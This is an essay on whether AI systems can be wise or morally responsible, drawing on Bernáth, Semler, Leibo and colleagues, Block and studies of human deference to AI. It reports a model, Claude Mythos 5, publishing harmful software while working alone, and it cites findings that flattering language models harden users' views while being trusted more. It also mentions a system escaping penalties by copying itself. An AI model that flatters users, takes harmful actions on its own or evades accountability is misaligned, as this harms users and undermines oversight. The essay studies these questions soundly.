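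Aristotle might object that wisdom is a virtue, and that we call states of mind virtues when they deserve praise. If nothing unconscious can deserve praise, nothing unconscious can be wise. But praise can mean judging that someone did well, or telling them so to please or encourage them. Historians still praise Pericles in the first sense, although he cannot hear them. If someone is wise, it follows only that they deserve praise in that sense.

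If Hart's two capacities are enough for moral responsibility, any machine with practical wisdom would be morally responsible. Many philosophers think that responsibility also requires consciousness. If they are right, the question is whether a wise judge needs whatever consciousness adds.

### The Extension Argument

In *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, Bernáth (2021) examines what he considers the most popular argument that moral responsibility does not require consciousness. He calls it the Extension Argument and finds its fullest versions in the work of Jaap Hage and Daniel Dennett.

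1. Highly developed unconscious machines and adult humans do not differ in any basic property that matters to moral responsibility.
2. If they do not, people should decide whether to hold either of them responsible by asking whether the practice has good results overall.
3. Holding unconscious machines responsible could turn out to have good results overall.
4. If holding a kind of being responsible has good results overall, that kind of being is responsible.
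5. Therefore unconscious machines could turn out to be morally responsible.

Hage appeals to science to defend the claim that humans and machines do not differ in any relevant way. Physical events in the brain seem to explain what people do, which leaves nothing for felt experience to cause. If feelings never influence human actions, a machine's lack of them can hardly matter. Hage also draws on Dennett, who thinks that people behave better when they know others will hold them responsible, and that nobody would have reason to care about a kind of responsibility that brought no social benefit. Hage adds that a sufficiently advanced program could also consider whether it is likely to be held responsible when deciding what to do.

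Bernáth thinks this is too weak to overcome two convictions people hold before doing any philosophy. One is that people understand why moral rules matter partly through their own experience of suffering and joy, which is close to Véliz's view. The other, which Robert Sparrow has also defended, is that blame is a mild punishment, and that nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. Bernáth imagines blaming a woman who replies that she sees why you are angry, should have acted differently and will do better, but that she feels nothing at all. You would wonder whether blaming her had any point, since telling her why she was wrong would have been enough. If she had done something evil, you would still want her to feel worse.

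Bernáth's main criticism is that the argument's premises do not fit together. Its defenders use science to dismiss the widely shared conviction that consciousness matters to responsibility, but then rely on a much more disputed ethical conviction, that good results are what justify holding anyone responsible. They could reply that ethical convictions are generally reliable and that science has refuted only the one about consciousness. That reply requires very strong scientific evidence, which Bernáth doubts they have. Nobody can explain how feelings cause physical events, but nobody can explain how brains produce feelings either, and few people conclude that feelings don't exist. People know from their own case that they have them. It seems just as obvious to someone who hits a finger with a hammer that the pain makes them pull their hand away.

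Bernáth also objects that being responsible is different from being useful to blame. When people ask whether someone is responsible for an accident, they look at what happened up to that point, not at what blaming the person would achieve. This seems right, since a teacher who blamed an innocent pupil might quieten a noisy class but would not make the pupil responsible for the noise.

He is less convincing when he doubts that anyone could find out whether holding machines responsible does good overall. The effects of a general change in morality would be very hard to predict, but regulators could start with something narrower, such as penalties for one type of trading system, and measure what happened.

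Responsible machines may still be possible even if one argument for them fails. Semler, writing four years later, argues from the capacities that make someone a moral agent, without claiming that feelings do nothing or that blame is justified by its results. Bernáth suggests a different strategy, based on the work of P. F. Strawson. If a community came to blame machines spontaneously, that practice might be enough to make the machines responsible. But he warns that people might be unable to blame a machine in this way without also regarding it as conscious.

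In a footnote, Bernáth grants that an unconscious machine might make proper decisions in morally complex situations, even though it could not understand why the rules it followed were good. So even if he is right about responsibility, his argument gives no reason to expect the machine to make worse decisions.

### Pride, shame and an apology without feeling

If Himma is right that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel something like pride or shame, then scolding an unconscious computer, however sophisticated, makes no more sense than scolding a tree.

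Semler replies by distinguishing being responsible from how people hold someone responsible. Suppose a philosophical zombie hurts somebody. It knows that it did wrong, can explain why and offers to compensate the victim. Semler sees no reason to deny that it is responsible just because it does not know how being hurt feels. Likewise, if it helps a stranger because that is right, it deserves praise, although praise meant to make it happy would be out of place. Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, also argues that some personal attitudes, such as love, could be fitting towards a sophisticated AI without consciousness.

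Himma is right about some kinds of blame. Parents who scold a child for hitting his sister usually want him to feel sorry. But they also want him to know what he did wrong, make it up to her and stop, and an unfeeling agent could do all of that. Bernáth's unmoved woman would make an unsettling friend, but she accepts fair criticism without becoming defensive, which is a quality people look for in an adviser.

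A person's promise to do better is worth something only if she keeps it. A language model can apologise well to one user and then make the same mistake with the next. This is a defect in its judgement as well as its apology, because a wise person learns from justified criticism. Developers can correct it by training the model on its mistakes, and nobody has shown that the model would also need to feel shame.

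Researchers can also check a model's explanation of its decision in a way that no hospital inquiry could check a doctor's. A doctor who made a bad decision can only report the reasons she remembers, and she may be wrong about them. Researchers can return a model to the moment of its decision, change one fact and see whether it decides differently, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But the researchers, rather than the model, are then doing much of the answering, and the public has to rely on the developer to let them.

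### Why a good machine might still not get the job

In *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, Semler (2025) asks what would follow if engineers built unconscious machines that were competent moral agents. If two human doctors are equally good at medicine and at the moral decisions that come with it, a hospital has no reason to prefer one of them. Semler argues that this indifference does not extend to a choice between a human and an equally competent machine, and gives the full argument in a doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025). The thesis is about future systems. Semler argues that existing ones lack beliefs and intentions and so are not agents.

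Semler identifies two asymmetries between people and these machines. The moral status asymmetry is that people can be wronged and the machines cannot, because a thing with no experience has no welfare to damage. Semler assumes this without argument, and acknowledges that some philosophers think a being could have moral status without consciousness. The affective asymmetry is that people feel emotions such as guilt and regret, while the machines could have only the thinking and behaviour that go with them.

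Whether the asymmetries matter depends on the job.

| Who decides | The decision | Semler's view |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanic | Whether a customer with a sick cat at home can jump the queue | A machine would do as well |
| A doctor at a single appointment | How seriously to take a complaint of pain | A machine would plausibly do as well |
| A doctor treating someone for years | Whether to try to change the patient's mind about refusing a drug | There may be reason to prefer a human |
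| A military commander | Whether to send a soldier on a mission that may kill her | Prefer a human |
| A juror | Whether to convict | Always prefer a human |

A commander belongs to a unit whose members trust one another and feel they are in it together, and a machine could not return that feeling. If a soldier dies, people also expect the commander to live with the decision. A machine could admit its mistake and change its methods, but some people would want more. Semler compares the machine to a company that has spilled oil into the sea. The company can pay for the damage and reform its safety procedures, and some philosophers think this gives it a working equivalent of guilt. People still want somebody to feel bad about what happened.

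None of this implies that the machine judges worse. Semler assumes in every example that the human and the machine are equally competent, and says that the reason to prefer humans is not that they decide better. Someone could accept that a machine would reach the right verdict more often than a human juror and still want human jurors.

The case of the juror depends partly on relationships, which is unconvincing because courts try to exclude jurors who have a relationship with the defendant. Semler takes a better reason from Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, which is that a juror should be someone who could be in the defendant's place. American federal courts do not allow non-citizens on juries, and the rule does not depend on their being worse at weighing evidence. But this reason has little to do with feeling, since a machine with a rich emotional life would still fail the test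 if nobody could ever put it on trial.

Preferring a less accurate human judge also harms the people who are judged wrongly as a result. Semler avoids this problem by assuming that the human and the machine are equally competent. If the machine were clearly better, an innocent defendant might gladly give up being judged by an equal.

Semler's account of punishment is closer to Himma's view than Semler intends. Semler says that because the machines cannot be wronged, people could permissibly reprogram or destroy them, and even punish them for things they had not done, if this had good results. But a practice that ignores whether the accused did anything wrong is more like maintenance than a way of holding anyone responsible.

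### An executor without feelings

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that societies can make AI systems accountable without settling these questions. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that communities assign to solve practical problems, and they see no need to assign the whole bundle at once. Maritime law already does something similar with ships. If a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind other companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim, without anyone having to believe that the ship is conscious.

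In one example from Leibo and colleagues, someone trains an AI system on their own personal data and names it sole executor of their will, with authority to settle disputes between relatives and run a charitable foundation in keeping with the dead person's values. They say the system's fitness for this work depends on how faithful it is to those values, how consistent and competent it is, and how well it resists manipulation, not on whether it can consciously form an intention. They accept that there is a good case for having a human sign off on its decisions and take responsibility for their fairness.

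Suppose the father in the hospice had left a will asking the executor to divide his estate "fairly". His daughter nursed him for a year, and his son came back only in the last week. Dividing the estate takes practical wisdom, since no rule sets how much a year of care or a late reconciliation should count. If an AI system does it and the daughter thinks the division is unjust, she needs somewhere to take her complaint and some way to get her money back.

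Leibo and colleagues describe ways an AI system could be made answerable. A state could require systems to register before they operate, and withdraw the registration of one that did harm. It could also require each system to have insurance or a fund to pay for damage. They take the idea of a fund from Roman law, under which an owner could give a slave a sum to trade with, and the owner's liability for the slave's business was limited to that sum. Registration would have to prevent a system from escaping a penalty by copying itself under a new name.

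Their proposal avoids Bernáth's objection that being responsible is different from being useful to blame. They deny that there is any deeper fact about responsibility, so they do not infer that the system is really responsible. This may be enough for the daughter. It would give her compensation, though not remorse, and most people with a complaint about a will mainly want the estate divided properly.

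The Roman precedent also shows the danger of a cap on liability, which protects the owner at the expense of everyone else. A company could give its riskiest decisions to a system with a small fund, keep the profits and leave the victims to bear any loss above the cap. Leibo and colleagues are most concerned with systems whose owner has died or cannot be found, and in those cases it makes sense to pursue the system itself. Where there is an owner, the system's accountability should add to the owner's and not replace it.

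Accountability of this kind is separate from wisdom. An executor might divide the estate foolishly despite having a large fund and a valid registration, or very well without either. The fund makes appointing an executor safer but does not improve the executor's judgement.

### Judging well and having the authority to decide

A lack of answerability is therefore mainly a reason against letting a system decide, and its strength depends on the decision. In the thesis, Semler argues that handing moral decisions to current systems can be wrong even when their answers are reliable. If a manager fires an employee unjustly, the manager has wronged her. If a system that is not an agent selects her for dismissal, she suffers the same harm, but nobody wrongs her by making the decision. Semler allows exceptions when little is at stake, or when the person affected would rather have a machine decide, perhaps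 because she cares only about being compensated for a mistake. Someone could accept all this and still think the system had chosen the right employee.

Wisdom requires only one part of answerability, the ability to recognise a sound objection and decide later cases differently because of it. Lacking this ability would be as serious a fault in a person as in a machine. Good judgement does not require a judge to be able to suffer for a mistake, or to hold a post from which others can remove them.

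Requiring a human to approve the system's decisions keeps someone answerable only if that person has the time and knowledge to reject them. A lawyer who signs 200 of the executor's decisions a day accepts the blame without judging any of them. If the system is the better judge, the lawyer will make some decisions worse by overruling it, so the daughter may have to choose between a fairer division of the estate and having a person to answer for it.

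She had no such choice to make when she asked the AI system what to tell her father. It only advised her and she made the decision, which is also why some people prefer to call these systems aids to human judgement. But if the hospice had recommended the system to families, somebody there would have to answer for the recommendation.

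## Which word fits: wise, functionally wise or wisdom-supporting

A hospice that offers families an AI system could describe it in several ways. Calling it a wise adviser is a claim about the system's own abilities. Promising wise advice is a claim only about its answers. Saying that it helps families judge for themselves is a claim about the families, which staff could check without knowing how the system works.

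### Block's machine

Functionalists think that a system with the right capacities is wise, whether or not it feels anything. This view is easy to confuse with the view that anything that behaves wisely is wise. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described an imaginary machine that would count as wise on the second view but not the first.

Block imagined a machine that has to hold a typed conversation for an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Programmers write and store every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible throughout. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth. The machine could seem as intelligent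 as any human being, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

If wise people chose the machine's replies, the daughter who types in her question gets the nurse's advice. If she adds that her father is confused, the machine finds a conversation that includes this fact and gives different advice. It would therefore pass even tests in which researchers vary the details of a dilemma. But the person who wrote the entry had already weighed the father's hope of a reconciliation against his peace of mind, and nothing in the machine does this.

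Nobody could build this machine. Even if only ten words could sensibly follow each word of a message, the number of possible 100-word messages would be a 1 followed by 100 zeros, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block was attacking a definition of intelligence, so he didn't need a practical design. But the count is useful for understanding real systems. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which is far too few to store a reply to everything a user might type. A language model that answers new questions sensibly must therefore be doing something more general than looking up replies, though it may still be cruder than judging.

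A functionalist can deny that Block's machine is wise and still call a zombie copy of the nurse wise, because the zombie would notice, compare and reconsider just as she does.

Functionalists must then explain which inner workings matter. One plausible requirement is that the same piece of understanding should guide many different responses. The nurse's grasp of what hope means to a dying man affects her advice to his daughter, her manner with him and what she says if his son phones the ward. In Block's machine these would be separate entries, and a programmer could change one without affecting the others. Researchers can test a language model for this by altering something inside it and checking whether its advice changes coherently across many situations.

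Philosophers who study knowledge distinguish reliabilist from responsibilist virtues, and Ohlhorst's *Virtues for AI* applies this distinction to machines. Reliabilist virtues consist in regularly getting the right result, as a good archer regularly hits the target. Responsibilist virtues also require good motivation. Ohlhorst describes a cautious option, which is to credit AI systems only with reliabilist virtues until some of them can seriously be called agents. He also describes a more liberal option, on which agency comes in degrees and some systems already weigh reasons before deciding. On the simplest version of reliabilism, Block's machine would have a virtue, because it regularly gives good answers. Functional wisdom therefore has to mean more than reliability, though it need not include a felt motive.

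### Wise conduct without a mind

Deflationists describe how a system behaves without making claims about its inner states. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defended a "mind-less morality" of this kind in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They define an agent as a system that interacts with its surroundings, can act without an outside prompt and can change the rules it acts by. In their view, it is a moral agent if its actions can do moral good or harm, even if it has no feelings, intentions or free will. It is a good one as long as its actions stay within a threshold.

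On this approach, whether something counts as an agent depends on what the observer can see. If the daughter used Block's machine, she would see only its replies and find that it adapted to what she told it. An engineer who could see the stored conversations would find a fixed list. Both descriptions could be right, each for a different purpose.

A hospital could treat wisdom the same way. Experienced staff could rate a system's advice for a year, and the hospital could call the system wise if enough of the advice met their standard. This is a sensible way to decide whether to keep using the system, but the ratings are weaker evidence of how it will advise a family unlike any it has dealt with before.

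Schuurman (2023), in *Virtue and Artificial Intelligence*, credits an AI system's good behaviour to people and calls it "virtue-by-proxy". The idea extends fellow computer scientist Nick Breems's proposal that developers can exercise their responsibility through a program that keeps working after their involvement ends. A humble programmer, for example, expects mistakes and writes software that checks for them. Schuurman points out that when developers train a model on human ratings, the virtues it imitates belong to the raters rather than the programmers.

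"By proxy" fits Block's machine, because somebody chose each of its replies, but it fits a language model less well. Nobody who trained the hospice system had considered this father and his son, and the many people whose writing and ratings shaped its answer might disagree about what to tell him. The nurse also learned from other people, but nobody calls her wise by proxy. Whether the phrase fits depends on how much of the judging the system has to do itself, which may be most of it in a new case.

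Schuurman denies that the machine itself could be virtuous, partly because its calculations determine its output in advance and so it has no control over what it does. But by that reasoning, anyone who thinks physical causes determine what happens in the brain would also have to deny that people control what they do.

Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp similarly concluded in 2022 that AI systems cannot be virtuous but can behave in a virtuous way, as Tabaczek reports in *Virtuous AI?* (2024). A deflationist could agree with them on the facts about every machine but say that "virtuous" need only mean behaving virtuously. They would then disagree about whether the word is misleading, which depends on who reads it. Engineers comparing two models will probably understand that "wise" refers to the answers, but a grieving woman who reads that her AI adviser is wise may assume that it cares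 about her.

### Changing what the word means

Some definitions of wisdom are broad enough to include very simple machines. *From Knowledge to Wisdom* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2023) defines it as the correct use of knowledge to create practical and ethical value through effective behaviour. An agent is wise if it meets a specification for doing this in every situation it may encounter. By this definition, an automatic door can be wise because it opens whenever someone needs it to and never closes on anyone.

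Practical wisdom is for situations that no rule decides, but a specification that covered every situation would itself be a very long rule. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen recognise that an agent with a poor specification may behave foolishly, and treat this as a design fault. On that view, the designer of a hospice adviser would have to decide in advance what every family should do, which would take a great deal of practical wisdom.

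They are more guarded about language models, to which they attribute "illusory wisdom". A model's contact with the world is indirect, since it comes only through what people have written. In their view, its advice can still be good. A user with doubts can ask the model for an explanation and for opposing arguments to find out whether the wisdom was illusory or well founded. This is good practical advice, because the daughter can judge the reasons for herself wherever they came from. But she would not learn from the explanation how the model reached its conclusion, because Block's machine could have stored explanations too.

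Tabaczek tries a minimal definition based on Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, in which a virtue is a stable and reliable disposition to use an ability in a way that improves whoever or whatever has it. A text-correction program that learned to handle words missing from its dictionary might meet this definition. But Aquinas also expected a virtuous person to grasp first principles and have well-ordered emotions, and Tabaczek thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will build an AI system with virtue of this human kind. It may be better not to describe what machines have in words that people developed for themselves. Ohlhorst similarly proposes that philosophers work out new "artificial virtues" for systems whose abilities are unlike ours. *Clockwork Courage* (Okamoto 2023), however, defends the idea of virtuous robots.

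The two imaginary cases show how much the choice of description matters.

| Description | What it requires | Block's machine | A zombie copy of the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise in Aristotle's full sense | Good judgement, good motives and the right feelings | No | No |
| Functionally wise | The capacities that reliably produce good judgement | No | Yes |
| Wise, as a loose description | Advice that competent judges would call wise | Yes | Yes |
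| Virtuous by proxy | Other people's good judgement, carried out by a machine | Yes | No |
| Wisdom-supporting | A good effect on somebody's judgement | Depends on the user | Depends on the user |

Current language models do more than look up answers, but their judgement has failed too often in tests for "functionally wise" to be accurate. Much of their advice is still good enough to be called wise in the loose sense.

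### Artificial phronesis as an aim

The phrase "artificial phronesis" often refers to something engineers should work towards. Sullins, in *Artificial Phronesis and the Social Robot*, argues that robots cannot become part of daily life without it. In any social situation, only a few of the vast number of possible actions are right, and a practically wise person quickly identifies them. Sullins adds that every important situation is unique, so the right response cannot be deduced from past situations alone. If robots have only programming and past data, and phronesis takes more than that, they will never have meaningful relationships with people.

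Sullins looks for a solution in the work of the American philosopher John Dewey, who tried to explain practical wisdom as a natural ability. If Dewey succeeded, agents other than humans might have it too. But the uniqueness of situations may be a smaller problem than Sullins suggests. The nurse learns from earlier deathbeds because they have a lot in common, even though each is unique. People also have to deal with new situations using what they learned from old ones, so uniqueness alone does not give them an advantage over a machine.

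The philosopher Shannon Vallor was more pessimistic at a 2016 workshop at Aarhus University. In *Artificial Phronēsis as a Regulative Ideal in Robot Ethics*, Vallor describes phronesis as combining moral understanding, perception, emotional attunement, perspective, imagination, deliberation and choice, and says artificial agents have none of these. The closest they came at the time was AlphaGo's skill at finding means to a single end. Vallor compares designing a robot for phronesis to designing a legal-aid program for the wisdom of a Supreme Court justice.

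Vallor still thinks the aim is worth keeping as a regulative ideal, a standard that guides people's efforts even though they don't expect to reach it. Engineers who compared their robot with a practically wise person would notice what a short list of rules left out. The description of what machines lack is now out of date, since language models can identify most of what matters in a dilemma. But the case for the ideal still applies, and it may be stronger now that developers say they want models to use judgement.

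An ideal is of little use to engineers unless they can tell which of two designs is closer to it. It is also risky as a slogan, because when a company says it is working towards practical wisdom, customers may think the product already has it.

### Leaving the wisdom with people

"Wisdom-supporting" has no agreed definition and doesn't seem to come from any one author. The idea behind it appears in *Engineered wisdom for learning machines*, where Karlan and Allen (2022) argue that the concept of practical wisdom is most useful for understanding what goes right or wrong when people and machines make decisions together. They focus on broad knowledge and skill, and on metacognition, especially awareness of one's own limits. Ordinary people can acquire both with training.

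Their main example is an accident in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a woman crossing the road with her bicycle. The software had tried several times to classify her but never identified her as a pedestrian. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong, but the car had been driving well and she had mostly been looking at her phone.

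Karlan and Allen partly blame the design. Uber could have foreseen that the software would make mistakes, and that someone with nothing to do for hours would get bored and start to trust the car. They want designers, programmers and marketing departments to plan for these problems, and call this "practical wisdom by design". Users need practical wisdom too. A loan officer who knows that a program may discriminate against minorities will look again when it rejects a minority applicant. People can learn such limits by trying to make a system fail in a safe practice version before they rely on it for real decisions.

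Karlan and Allen leave open how far wisdom has to be moral, although they want users to learn about the ethical issues in their decisions. The answer affects which tools count as wisdom-supporting. A dishonest loan officer could use the same knowledge of the program's limits to discriminate without being caught, and a tool that helped the officer do this would support cleverness rather than wisdom.

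Koon (2025), in *Developing "Full Stack" Augmented Human Intelligence*, comes closer to proposing wisdom-supporting systems, though under another name. Koon points out that humans are kept in charge of AI systems for their wisdom, but often reason hastily and narrowly. Courses in critical thinking have had moderate or inconsistent results, partly because people take them years before they need the skills. An AI tool could help people while they are making a decision. It could present the views of everyone the decision affects, or compare a committee's discussion with its stated values. An investment tool could show a company's likely effects on human rights as well as its profits.

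Koon wants such tools to be "preconclusive", meaning that they offer information and ways of thinking about a problem but leave the conclusion to the user. In the hospice, a tool like this might ask the daughter what her father has said about her brother lately and what she is most afraid of. Leaving the decision to her would protect her judgement, but she is exhausted and has perhaps a week, and answering all her questions with more questions would not help her much. Koon is only proposing these tools and reports no experiments that show whether they would work.

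One reason to call a system "wisdom-supporting" is that the term is more accurate. It describes an effect on people, which researchers can measure, and it requires no theory of what goes on inside the machine. It also keeps attention on the person who makes the decision and is accountable for it, and Semler gives further reasons to want this in some roles. Like "functionally wise", the term leaves open whether the system is conscious.

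People also hope that a modest label will reduce over-trust. Karlan and Allen make a related point about companies that advertise their AI as "safe". Safety depends on how people use a system, so a kidnapper who uses a flawless face-recognition program to find a victim is not using it safely. Customers who read that a product is safe may stop watching for mistakes, and so may those who read that it is wise. But "wisdom-supporting" is also a compliment, which companies would gladly use in advertising. Whether it makes anyone more careful is an open question that a simple experiment could answer.

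### An agent that supports nobody

Calling an AI system "wisdom-supporting" assumes that somebody else is judging. If the AI executor divides the father's estate overnight and sends the letters in the morning, it has not supported the judgement of the heirs, who only learn the result. Nor has it supported the father's, since he died without deciding what a year of his daughter's care was worth. If he had left detailed wishes, the executor might have been carrying out his judgement. As things are, it made the judgement itself, and calling it wisdom-supporting would hide that. People can still ask whether it is functionally wise, meaning whether it judged well and has the capacities to go on doing so.

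The same is true of an agent that works alone for hours on an assigned task. When Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software, it showed a lack of wisdom in its own actions, not in advice to someone else.

Even for advice, "wisdom-supporting" describes how a system is used rather than the system itself. The AI system would support the daughter's judgement if she thought about its suggestion, noticed that it had overlooked how tired her father gets in the evening, and chose a better time to speak to him. The same system would replace another person's judgement if that person copied the suggestion word for word into a message to a relative.

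Something that supports wisdom may or may not be wise itself. Keeping a diary can help people judge well, though nobody thinks the diary is wise. The nurse, who is wise, also supports the daughter's judgement. So a system could be functionally wise, wisdom-supporting or both, and calling it wisdom-supporting gives no reason to deny that it is functionally wise.

### Whether the help makes people wiser

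A system might also make people's judgement worse. *Against Moral Deference* (Yang, 2026) answers a version of this worry from the philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman. They start from Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom by using it. If AI gradually takes over decisions about hiring, loans and sharing resources, people will have fewer chances to practise. Aristotle also thought that reasoning well about what to do was part of a good life, not just a way to get good results, so people would lose something by leaving these decisions to a machine even if it decided better.

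*Practical Wisdom*, by Barry Schwartz and Kenneth Sharpe, illustrates the loss with a case from before modern AI. A man who had lost his job panicked about feeding his family and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania, gave him less than the prescribed minimum sentence and let him out during the day to work. He served his time and found another job, but the prosecution appealed and a higher court insisted on the minimum. Forer imposed it and then resigned. Her experience shows that losing discretion can demoralise a good judge, but it doesn't show that her judgement got worse. New judges who never have the discretion from which she learned are more likely to lose out.

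Yang replies that AI need not have this effect, because it cannot bear moral responsibility. Like Véliz, Yang thinks that a machine without feelings cannot really understand what matters morally. People therefore remain responsible and have a strong incentive to stay involved. They can heed a system without deferring to it, a distinction drawn by Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku. Deferring means giving up one's own judgement, while heeding means considering the system's opinion carefully and then deciding for oneself.

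Yang goes further and argues that working with a machine can improve people's practical wisdom. A hospital committee that allocates organs could have a system collect records, estimate survival and find similar cases. The members would have more time to discuss how to weigh the length of a patient's life against its quality. If the system's conclusion differed from theirs, they would have to examine the reasoning behind it, and would learn something whether it was right or wrong.

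Yang also argues for keeping people in charge because small error rates add up when a decision takes many judgements. A system that is right 95% of the time will get ten judgements in a row right only about 60% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. Errors add up for human committees too, so this argument supports human control only if people make fewer mistakes than the system or can catch the ones it makes.

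The weak point in Yang's reply is the inference that people who are responsible will stay involved. The Uber employee was responsible for the car, and a person's life depended on her attention, but she still took her eyes off the road. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Yang discusses a similar problem, described by the philosopher Albert Borgmann, in which people come home tired, know that a walk would do them good, and watch television instead. Yang thinks moral decisions are different because more is at stake. But people often can't tell at the time which decisions will matter, and after many hours of good driving or many good recommendations, the next decision feels routine.

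Yang recognises that children may need protection from relying on AI too early, but trusts adults who already have good judgement to keep it. A study of experienced doctors, who were responsible adults with a lot at stake, gives some reason to doubt this. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI system to help find growths. The share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the fall, and spotting a growth is a much narrower skill than practical wisdom.

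People also find it hard to tell whether they themselves are heeding advice or deferring to it. Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl (2023) showed 767 Americans advice from ChatGPT, then asked them whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had argued for both answers on different occasions, and people tended to agree with whichever advice they had read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. Yet 80% said they would have given the same answer without the advice. Many of them had presumably deferred to some extent while believing they had made up their own minds.

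By contrast, Schuurman describes an earlier experiment in which Boyoung Kim and colleagues had a robot advise people to be honest. They concluded that robots may not be suitable as moral advisers. Schuurman expects small, repeated nudges to have more effect than spoken advice because they shape habits. For example, an app can remind people to exercise or pray, and a video service that starts the next episode automatically can encourage sloth.

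The most relevant evidence comes from two experiments with 1,604 people, reported by Myra Cheng and colleagues in 2025. Some participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a language model. After talking to a model that flattered them, people were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. This is close to the opposite of what psychologists mean by wise reasoning, which includes taking the other person's view seriously. But people rated the flattering answers as better and trusted that model more. The hospice therefore couldn't find out whether its system supported families' judgement just by asking the families if it had helped.

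Design can make a large difference. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than students without one, but did 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave teacher-prepared hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. The study tested mathematics, not practical wisdom, but the result is encouraging for Koon's idea of leaving the conclusion to the user.

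These effects would matter more for a trainee nurse than for the daughter. The daughter will make this decision only once, so she has little to lose if the system does some of her thinking, as long as its advice is good. The experienced nurse learned her judgement partly from conversations that went badly after she had decided for herself what to say. A trainee who passes on the system's advice for years may learn much less from her conversations. The hospice could ask trainees to write down their own advice before they see the system's, and occasionally test them on cases without it.
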